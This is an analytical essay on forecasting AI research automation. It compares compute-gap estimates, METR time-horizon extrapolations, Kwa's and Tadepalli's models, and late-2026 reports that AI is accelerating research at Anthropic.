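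The direct approach is easier to test than biological anchors because it also makes predictions about shorter texts and smaller models. Barnett and Besiroglu propose experiments to measure how quickly people can tell a model's text from a human's. But until someone runs them, their estimate is hardly more precise than Cotra's. The reducible loss falls so slowly that fooling the judge for ten times as many tokens takes about 6.5 OOMs more compute. Epoch AI chose the slowdown factor by polling its own staff, which gave 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. Moving from one to the other shifts the bound by more than 9 OOMs.

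The method also extends a scaling law for ordinary internet text about 10 OOMs beyond the largest training run of the time. Barnett suggests adding perhaps 2 OOMs because scientific text is harder. A more serious problem is that automated research matters mainly for its discoveries, and a paper can look like a scientist's work without reporting a real one. A judge with unlimited time could repeat the experiments, but a judge who only reads the text might not notice.

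### What happened when the inputs changed

Davidson's model, with the settings he chose, originally predicted that AI would be able to do all cognitive tasks around 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that compute and algorithms have since grown faster than he expected. With newer data, the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE*, which sets its compute requirement in the same way, gives 2034.

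Part of the reason is that Davidson chose a slow rate of algorithmic progress. He assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, or grew about 1.3-fold a year, which adds 1.2 OOMs in a decade. The estimate of threefold growth a year from historical language models adds 4.8 OOMs. He chose the slower rate because he expected methods for training human-level AI to improve more slowly than methods for particular tasks. Using the faster rate requires assuming that gains measured on language models reduce the requirement for full automation by the same factor.

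The earlier dates therefore show that the model is sensitive to growth rates, but they provide little evidence about whether 10³⁶ FLOP is the right distance. The distance affects the forecast about as much as growth rates do. When Davidson reran his simulations with a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, the median date moved from 2043 to 2033.

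## Can measured task performance supply the distance instead?

Distances based on the brain and the economy vary by many orders of magnitude (OOMs), and nobody can check most of them against existing models. Newer forecasts start from what AI can already do. They extend the trend in the length of tasks that models complete, or in the share of research that AI takes over, until it reaches a level that counts as automated research. This avoids guessing how much compute learning requires, but the forecaster still has to choose the level.

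### From time horizon to a distance

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite contains 228 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. According to Tadepalli, METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. If nobody has succeeded, it uses an estimate. METR then runs an AI model on the tasks and fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. The time horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and about every 131 days from 2023.

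To turn this trend into a distance, we need a target and a slope. Suppose automated research requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, and the best models have a horizon of 16 hours. The horizon must then grow 125-fold. If ten times the compute makes the horizon five times as long, as *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* suggests, the distance is 3 OOMs of compute, because 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

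That slope already includes algorithmic progress, so these are OOMs of physical compute. The Llama and Qwen families give a slope for effective compute of 2.8 times per OOM, which makes the same distance 4.6 OOMs. The distance also depends on how a year is defined. A forecaster who used the 8,760 hours in a calendar year instead of 2,000 would add another 1.4 OOMs.

### Choosing the horizon of an Automated Coder

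*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, from December 2025, uses time horizon to predict the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a project's whole coding staff. It has to be as productive as the project's human coders would be without AI, while using no more than 5% of the project's compute. The model finds the effective compute this requires as follows:

1. Choose a time horizon that would be long enough for an Automated Coder.
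2. Convert the past trend in horizons over time into a trend over effective compute.
3. Extend that trend to the chosen horizon and read off the effective compute.
4. Optionally, add a further gap, in case a model that reaches the horizon still falls short of an Automated Coder.

The model uses the horizon only to set this requirement. A separate S-shaped curve then gives the share of coding that less capable AI can do.

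The forecasters disagree widely about step 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, asks whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability is enough or whether 100 years is needed. His colleague Eli Lifland uses a central estimate of about 125 years. One reader objected that even three years was far more than AI would need to automate most coding, and Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was too much for that purpose. A possible defence of the higher estimate is that real projects depend on unwritten knowledge that test tasks leave out, so a model might need a very long horizon on tidy tasks to manage a much shorter project in a real company.

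The distance also depends on whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. If the next doubling takes d OOMs, and each later one takes r times as many as its predecessor, then n doublings take

d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

When r equals 1, every doubling takes the same number of OOMs, so n doublings take n × d OOMs. When r is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take only d / (1 − r) OOMs, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite amount of effective compute. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and sets d at 0.66, the number of OOMs per doubling on the Llama and Qwen slope.

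| Required horizon | OOMs if r = 1 | OOMs if r = 0.9 | OOMs if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| One working year | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 125 working years | 9.2 | 5.1 | 3.2 |

Requiring a horizon of 125 years instead of one month adds 7 OOMs if doublings don't get easier, but only 1.4 if each doubling takes 20% less effective compute than the last. Small changes in r therefore matter a great deal to a forecaster who requires a very long horizon.

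Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, reports that changing this one assumption can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's settings, which include a shorter required horizon, assuming that doublings don't get easier moves the date from 2029 to 2034. Also assuming that horizons keep doubling every four months, as they seem to have done recently, makes it 2030.

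### Do longer tasks get easier?

Lifland gives two reasons for thinking so in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026. First, AI should eventually be better than people at tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite. Second, AI seems to need fewer new skills to go from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks than from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. A model that can plan, notice mistakes and change course over 100 years of work already has most of the skills it needs for 500 years.

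These are sensible reasons to expect horizon growth to speed up eventually, but we can't work out from them when it will. Horizons could grow at a steady rate until they reached a year and then shoot up, or their growth could start speeding up tomorrow. Lifland set the parameter mainly by writing down how hard various jumps seemed to him, before he knew what his answers implied for the model. He also gave a little weight to how well the parameter fitted past data. He expects success rates to fall less steeply with task length as models get better at long projects, but says this doesn't seem to be happening yet.

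If horizons accelerate towards infinity while ability rises steadily, a given level of coding ability corresponds to a longer horizon than it would on a steady trend, so the horizon required of an Automated Coder should be longer too. A forecaster who makes doublings easier but leaves the required horizon unchanged gets an earlier date without any new evidence that models are better at coding. Kokotajlo accepts that switching between the two trends changes how he interprets a horizon, and that the required horizon is therefore unsettled.

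METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argued that its forecasts could withstand large measurement errors. If every measured horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the arrival date would change by only about two years. That is correct when horizons double every seven months, since a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings. But the uncertainty about which horizon is enough is much larger than this measurement error. One month and 125 years differ by a factor of 1,500, which is 10.5 doublings, or about six years at the same pace.

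### Skipping the horizon

Kwa thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to settle how quickly doublings get easier. His own model has 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures model's 33, and it relates effective compute directly to f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = v × ln(E / E_half)

E is effective compute, E_half is the amount at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation follows. This is a logistic, or S-shaped, curve. To find the distance from 50% to 99%:

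1. At 50%, f / (1 − f) is 1 and its logarithm is 0.
2. At 99%, f / (1 − f) is 99 and its logarithm is 4.6.
3. Effective compute must therefore grow by a factor of e^(4.6/v).
4. Dividing 4.6/v by ln 10, which is 2.3, gives a distance of 2/v OOMs.

Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the distance is between 3.0 and 8.4 OOMs. He estimates that in January 2026 AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks. If the true figure was 25%, reaching 50% takes another 0.7 to 2.0 OOMs, for a total of 3.7 to 10.4.

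| Rise in automated share | OOMs if 1/v = 1.5 | OOMs if 1/v = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 50% to 90% | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 50% to 99% | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| 50% to 99.9% | 4.5 | 12.6 |

Kwa took the parameters from other models and from asking people, and he calls them "basically educated guesses". David Rein, who co-wrote METR's research on time horizons, would put 1/v between 2.1 and 4.2. That would raise the lower estimate of the distance between 50% and 99% to 4.2 OOMs.

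The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Kwa chose a logistic because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 100%, and because it seems natural that each gain in ability should automate a constant fraction of the remaining work. Near the top, every tenfold cut in the human share takes about 1/v OOMs. The automated share never reaches 100%, so no finite distance leads to full automation. Kwa calls this deliberately conservative. In the AI Futures model, the corresponding curve for coding approaches 105% by default, so it passes 100% at a definite point.

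Automating 99% of the tasks leaves 100 times as many people for each remaining one. METR's model raises labour to a power α below 1, because extra researchers get in each other's way and still have to share the same compute. Kwa's ranges put α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so with compute held fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research output by only 1.6 to 5.

In principle, researchers can measure v by tracking how much AI speeds up work. If people handle only the tasks that AI can't do, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f), so a 1.6-fold speed-up means that AI does 37.5% of the work. Suppose AI does that share today and effective compute has grown 13-fold in a year, as Kwa's growth rates imply. The distance depends on how much of the work AI did a year ago.

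| Share automated a year ago | Speed-up a year ago | OOMs from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11× | 3.0 |
| 20% | 1.25× | 5.8 |
| 30% | 1.43× | 15 |

Small differences in the speed-up a year ago therefore make the difference between a distance of 3 OOMs and one of 15. People's impressions aren't reliable enough to settle which is right, since participants in a METR study systematically overestimated how much AI was helping them. Controlled experiments have also become harder to run. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, who was working at METR when he interviewed Lifland, said that hardly anyone is now willing to give up AI for a comparison.

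Kwa would like to test the model on data from before 2026 but doubts this is feasible, because AI did so little of the work before 2025. His approach avoids having to interpret a 125-year task, but it depends on a quantity that nobody has yet measured well.

### Capability and efficiency

Kwa assumes that AI works so quickly on the tasks it can do that only human labour holds research back. Tadepalli drops this assumption and separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Combining them into one number implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

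In the model, research needs many different tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. If L is the number of human researchers and X is the amount of AI labour, measured in the number of researchers it equals, research capacity can't exceed either of these limits:

- L + X, the total supply of labour
- L / (1 − f)^(1/(1 − σ)), the most that people can support while they still have to do the remaining tasks

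Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, which makes the exponent about 2.6.

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips to run AI equal to another 100. If AI can do half of the tasks, cutting the compute it needs to zero raises research capacity to at most 5.9 times what the people could do alone, because they still have to do the other half. If AI instead learns to do 99% of the tasks but needs as much compute as before, capacity can at most double, because the company still has only 200 researchers' worth of labour. A large gain in efficiency therefore can't make up for a lack of capability, as in the first case, or vice versa, as in the second.

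This matters for the distance because a training run's effective compute indicates how capable a model is, but not how many copies a company can afford to run. Two companies could therefore reach 99% at the same point on the training axis and get very different amounts of research from their models. Tadepalli also uses the term "effective compute", but for X, the labour that comes from running models.

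Tadepalli mainly asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed human staff. For this to happen, each doubling of cumulative research must more than double both efficiency and the limit that human tasks impose. His central estimates are 1.07 doublings for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the human limit (0.60 to 8.22). Both exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency is the smaller of the two in 80% of them. If this is right, AI could become able to do most research tasks well before it is efficient enough to speed up research greatly.

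### How much work does each doubling automate?

To estimate how fast capability grows, Tadepalli combines METR's horizons with the distribution of task lengths. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The share of work left to people is then the share of working hours in tasks longer than the horizon h. Above four hours, he fits this with a Pareto distribution, in which the share falls as a power of length:

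1 − f = (share of hours in tasks over 4 hours) × (h/4)^(−k)

Each doubling of h multiplies the share of work that people still do by 2^(−k), whatever the starting point. With Tadepalli's central estimate of k = 1.31, this factor is 0.40, so each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. His range for k is 0.52 to 1.87.

We can turn this into a distance with the Llama and Qwen slope. Going from 50% to 99% means cutting the human share fiftyfold.

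| k | Remaining work automated per doubling | Doublings from 50% to 99% | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 30% | 10.9 | 7.2 |
| 1.31 | 60% | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 1.87 | 73% | 3.0 | 2.0 |

This range of 2.0 to 7.2 OOMs is similar to Kwa's 3.0 to 8.4. Both models assume that the human share eventually falls as a power of effective compute, and the ranges overlap because the exponents guessed for the two models are similar. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but neither exponent comes from a record of how AI researchers spend their time. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 kinds of task, but it has published only totals.

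The estimates of k rest on little data. The central estimate comes from the 15 tasks longer than four hours for which METR has measured human times. Starting the fit at one hour lowers k to 0.52. The upper estimate comes from a study in which METR asked open-source programmers to choose jobs of at most two hours, so long jobs must be rarer in that data than in reality.

The fitted curve also gives a strange estimate of the share of work that AI can do today. In METR's task set, tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours. With k at 1.31, the curve implies that tasks longer than 16 hours account for only 12%, so a model with a 16-hour horizon could do 88% of the work. Tadepalli doesn't make this calculation, since he needs only the rate at which the remaining share shrinks. But it shows how little METR's tasks resemble a sample of AI research. The set includes few very long tasks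 because they are expensive to build and time, whereas research projects often last for months.

### Horizons beyond 16 hours

METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Tadepalli's account of the suite shows why, since only five of the 31 tasks that METR estimates at eight hours or more have measured human times, and the longest of these is 18.5 hours. The seven doublings from 16 to 2,000 hours therefore lie almost entirely beyond the longest human time METR has measured.

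Kokotajlo worries in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that METR will have largely given up on measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks are expensive to prepare. We might then be unable to tell whether horizons were growing steadily or shooting up, which is what separates the earliest and latest dates in Kwa's example. Lifland told AXRP that METR's task suite was already close to its limit. He had hoped to use measurements of how much AI speeds up coding instead, but the problem with these is that people won't work without AI.

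Even the measured lengths are hard to interpret. METR averages only successful human attempts, so if one person in 10,000 can do a task and takes an hour, it counts as a one-hour task. Filan points out that an AI could solve 30% of such tasks, far more than nearly any person, and still have a 50% horizon of less than an hour. Kokotajlo believes more skilled people tended to attempt the longer tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. He also notes that the way METR fits its curve can shorten a model's horizon when the model improves on some tasks. He guesses these problems make little practical difference to the trend, but they matter more when a forecaster has to name an exact horizon.

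### From coding to research

METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and they require little outside context. METR rates each task on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals. The average task has 3.2 of these features and none has more than 8, but research is often messier.

The AI Futures model incorporates part of this objection. Its Automated Coder does not automate research, because people still choose the experiments and interpret the results. The model treats these skills separately as research taste, and predicts a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher. It assumes that a researcher in the top 0.1% gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Lifland recalls that unlimited coding labour alone would make research only about 15 times faster, because the company would still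 have limited compute for experiments and no better ideas about which to run.

A horizon measured on software therefore gives only the distance to the Automated Coder. For the rest, the forecasters look at how quickly AI has moved from median to top human performance in other fields, and assume that research taste will improve similarly. That is reasonable, but a 125-year time horizon on coding tasks doesn't measure how well a model chooses experiments. Kokotajlo says that, if he had the data, he would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding than guess which horizon corresponds to a particular level of that skill.

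Kwa's model doesn't treat taste as a separate skill. He sees the early stages of taste as continuous with the planning that coding already requires, and he leaves out the later stages. The continuity is plausible, since nobody can finish a year-long software project without making many choices about what to try, but those choices serve a goal that someone else has set.

### When success half the time isn't enough

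A company would not replace its researchers with a system that fails at half of its projects. If the risk of a fatal mistake is constant throughout a task, as in the earlier argument for a straight line, a model's success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon. A model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of five-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes. The same formula gives the 50% horizon a model would need for year-long projects.

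| Success required on year-long projects | 50% horizon needed | OOMs from a 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 working year | 4.6 |
| 80% | 3.1 working years | 5.7 |
| 90% | 6.6 working years | 6.4 |
| 99% | 69 working years | 8.7 |

Requiring a 99% success rate instead of 50% adds about 4 OOMs. This makes Lifland's 125 years seem less odd. Although nobody needs a coder that can work on one task for a century, a model that could usually do so would almost never fail at a month-long task.

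The table may overstate the difficulty, because a company can check the work and try again. Seven independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would include at least one success 99% of the time. As with AlphaCode's candidate programs, repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one worked. Checking seven sets of findings from a year-long research project could take months, and seven copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

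## How does an uncertain distance become a date, and how do the forecasts stand in late 2026?

Forecasters choose a gap and a growth rate for effective compute, then divide the gap by the growth rate to get the number of years left. The table uses values from the ranges already described.

| Gap | Years at 0.5 OOMs a year | Years at 1 OOM a year | Years at 2 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
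| 4 OOMs | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 OOMs | 16 | 8 | 4 |

In every column, the largest gap takes eight times as long to close as the smallest. At 1 OOM a year from the end of 2026, automated research would arrive at the end of 2027 if the gap is 1 OOM and at the end of 2034 if it is 8. Uncertainty about the growth rate widens the range by another factor of four, so the dates in the table run from mid-2027 to the end of 2042.

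### If growth slows down or speeds up

Effective compute is unlikely to grow at a constant rate for sixteen years. In an addendum to Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects growth to slow several-fold after the early 2030s. A million dollars once seemed an outrageous price for training a model, and he expects clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion by the end of the decade. After that, spending can hardly grow faster than the economy, and economic growth of 2% a year adds less than 0.1 OOM in a decade. AI chips have improved unusually fast because designers specialised them, for example by replacing 64-bit numbers with 8-bit ones, but that specialisation can only happen once. Ordinary chips improved by 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade even in their best years. He also expects algorithmic progress to slow because most talented people will already be working on AI, though he is least sure about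 this.

AI that speeds up its own research would have the opposite effect. The next table compares constant growth of 1 OOM a year with a made-up slowdown and a made-up speed-up. In the slowdown, growth falls to 0.3 OOMs a year after four years. In the speed-up, the growth rate starts at 1 OOM a year and doubles every year, so a gap of D OOMs takes log₂(1 + 0.69D) years to close.

| Gap | Years at constant growth | Years with the slowdown | Years with the speed-up |
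|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 OOMs | 4 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 8 OOMs | 8 | 17.3 | 2.7 |

An error in the gap shifts the date more if growth slows and less if it speeds up. If the gap is small, AI may take over much of the research before companies run short of money, but if it is large, spending may level off before AI can do enough research to compensate. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project gives slower growth in compute and staff as a reason its later dates are spread over more years.

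Thomas Kwa's model, in the research note for METR described earlier, includes both effects. In the model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then its growth slows gradually from 2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2058. The number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Meanwhile, AI takes over more of the work. The median date for automating 99% of AI research is around 2032.

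Dividing the gap by the initial growth rate gives nearly the same answer. The middle of Kwa's range of gaps is about 7 OOMs, and effective compute initially grows by about 1.1 OOMs a year, so the gap would close in the first half of 2032. The speed-up and the slowdown therefore seem to roughly cancel in the median case.

Kwa believes any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. In his own model, a later date requires both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to research. But if AI could do only 10% of research tasks in January 2026, well below his estimate, reaching 50% would take 1.4 to 4.0 orders of magnitude instead of at most 2.0.

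### Spreading the uncertainty over orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner used to doubt that AI as capable as human experts was especially likely to arrive this decade, because it seemed to assume that we live at a special time. He changed his mind when he decided that we should be uncertain about the number of OOMs required, not directly about the number of years. He expects effective compute to grow by more than 10 OOMs over the whole decade. At the old pace of chip progress alone, 10 OOMs would take 65 to 100 years. His argument comes down to a multiplication:

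probability per year = probability per OOM × OOMs per year

If developers pass through more OOMs in a year, they are more likely to reach the required level in that year.

Aschenbrenner doesn't give a probability distribution, but we can test the argument with a simple one. If the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next 10 OOMs, there is a 50% chance that automated research arrives within the first 5. If the range is 16 OOMs, the chance is only 31%.

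We also have to update the probabilities as time passes. If 4 of the 10 OOMs go by without automated research, the remaining probability is spread over 6 OOMs, so the probability for the next one rises from 10% to 1/6, or about 17%.

To convert this to years, suppose effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year for five years and by 0.25 a year afterwards.

| Range of possible requirements | Chance per year, first five years | Chance per year afterwards | Median wait |
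|---|---|---|---|
| 10 OOMs | 10% | 2.5% | 5 years |
| 16 OOMs | 6.3% | 1.6% | 17 years |

Whether the range is 10 or 16 OOMs, the most likely years are in the period of fast growth. This supports Aschenbrenner's conclusion that the most likely year is "later this decade or so". That conclusion would fail only if each OOM in the slow period were more than four times as likely to be enough as each OOM in the fast one. But the median wait is more than three times as long with the wider range, and he accepts that people can reasonably disagree about the median.

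The result therefore depends on the ends of the range. The lower end is easy to justify, since existing models can't automate research. An upper end of 16 OOMs has some basis, because it is roughly the distance from GPT-4's training compute to Cotra's evolution anchor if we ignore algorithmic improvements between 2020 and GPT-4, though Cotra allowed for a higher requirement. An upper end of 10 is harder to justify. Aschenbrenner expects about that many OOMs this decade, so a forecaster who chose 10 for that reason would be assuming from the start that automated research will arrive this decade.

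A uniform distribution is a natural choice for someone who has no idea how large the requirement is, but it behaves oddly at the upper end. If 9 of the 10 OOMs passed without success, it would make automated research certain in the tenth, whereas a sensible person would start to doubt the range. Forecasters can reduce this problem by allowing for the possibility that no amount of compute is enough with existing methods. If they give that possibility a 20% chance, the probability of success within the first 5 of 10 OOMs falls from 50% to 40%. After 4 OOMs without success, the probability of success in the next one is 12% instead of 17%.

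Aschenbrenner's argument is a good reason not to spread the probability evenly over a century, but it doesn't determine how much of that probability belongs in this decade. That depends mostly on how many OOMs the forecaster thinks might be needed.

### Training compute since GPT-4

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, which was released 28 months after GPT-4, in July 2025. That is a 25-fold increase, or 1.4 OOMs. At the same pace, the largest model at the end of 2027 would be trained with about 2.9 OOMs more physical compute than GPT-4, which is within Aschenbrenner's range of 2 to 3.

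It is hard to tell whether that pace has continued. GPT-5 used much less compute than Grok 4, and there seem to be no public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026.

### How much research AI does

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own assessment, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028.

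Anthropic published its own measure the same month. The share of its AI research that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. A straight line through the percentages reaches 99% in early 2028. A straight line in log-odds, the unit in Kwa's model, reaches 99% around the middle of 2027, or sooner if the February share was far below 1%. Two data points aren't enough to tell which line is better. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and because the measure counts supervised work, research would still need people even at 99%.

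Output figures have similar problems. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity better than quality.

In an independent test reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

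Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and developers have since released stronger models. But this test is closer to real research than a coding benchmark is. Its results suggest that engineering was no longer the main obstacle, which adds to the doubts about forecasts based on coding tasks.

### Has research at Anthropic sped up?

The most important new evidence in late 2026 concerns the growth rate. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on compute, staffing and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true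 multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's models seem to have improved as much in the past year as in the previous two.

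*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies gives 1.4 rather than 1.9. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores less reliable.

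METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, and that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump, at Claude Mythos, followed by the old rate of progress. Adding the newest internal models makes that harder to argue and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so the evidence for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test.

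METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review.

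Nobody outside the two organisations can check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says publishing it would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a reasonable concern, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the 80%.

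Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) question METR's independence because it relies on Anthropic for access. But in May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said in November that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

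That August report said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. The private version's central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

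The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the review. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR compares it with a period that may have been unusually slow, so twice METR's baseline might not meet the threshold.

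Suppose effective compute used to grow by 1 order of magnitude (OOM) a year, half from compute and half from algorithms, and each OOM still adds the same number of points to the index. If effective compute now grows by 1.9 OOMs a year and compute still supplies 0.5, algorithms would supply the other 1.4. They would then multiply effective compute by 25 a year, instead of about 3. The same scores could also mean that each OOM now adds more points, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the index alone.

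For a gap of 4 OOMs, the range of estimates gives quite different dates if the new rate stays constant.

| Estimated acceleration | OOMs a year | Years for 4 OOMs | Date, counting from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.1 | 3.6 | Mid-2030 |
| 1.4× | 1.4 | 2.9 | Autumn 2029 |
| 1.9× | 1.9 | 2.1 | December 2028 |
| 2.9× | 2.9 | 1.4 | Spring 2028 |

### How AI Futures changed its dates in 2026

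The AI Futures forecasters are best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. Lifland told AXRP that this timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing in 2024, but that the median had moved later by the time they published.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July. They moved their other forecasts earlier during the year, but those forecasts are for different milestones, so the dates below are not all directly comparable.

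| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 |
| February 2026 | Full coding automation to superintelligence, at 65% of the scenario's pace | Late 2027 to mid-2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, Kokotajlo | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, all the forecasters | Probably 2027 |

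AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder more than a year earlier, and Lifland's by a similar amount. It also estimated that time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had come to prefer extrapolating uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding, over extrapolating time horizons. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles. For example, if uplift is 1.6 today and has to reach 20, a threshold the forecaster must choose, then uplift minus 1 must grow from 0.6 to 19. That takes about five doublings, or two and a half years if each doubling takes six months.

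The large change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say METR's report influenced them more than any other source. They calculate that AI progress has been 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. We get the same figure by adding METR's 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1. If nobody deliberately slows development by much, they now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

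A faster rate on its own would shorten the wait without changing the gap. The gap shrinks too because, in these models, AI can speed up research this much only if it already does a large part of the work. Kwa's model shows the size of the effect:

1. If algorithms used to supply 0.5 of each year's 1 OOM, and AI raises the total to 1.7, algorithms must now supply 1.2. That is 2.4 times as much.
2. Kwa raises research labour to a power of at most about 0.35. A 2.4-fold increase in research output, with compute fixed, therefore requires at least a 12-fold increase in labour.
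3. A 12-fold increase means that AI does about 92% of the tasks, since people are left with one twelfth.
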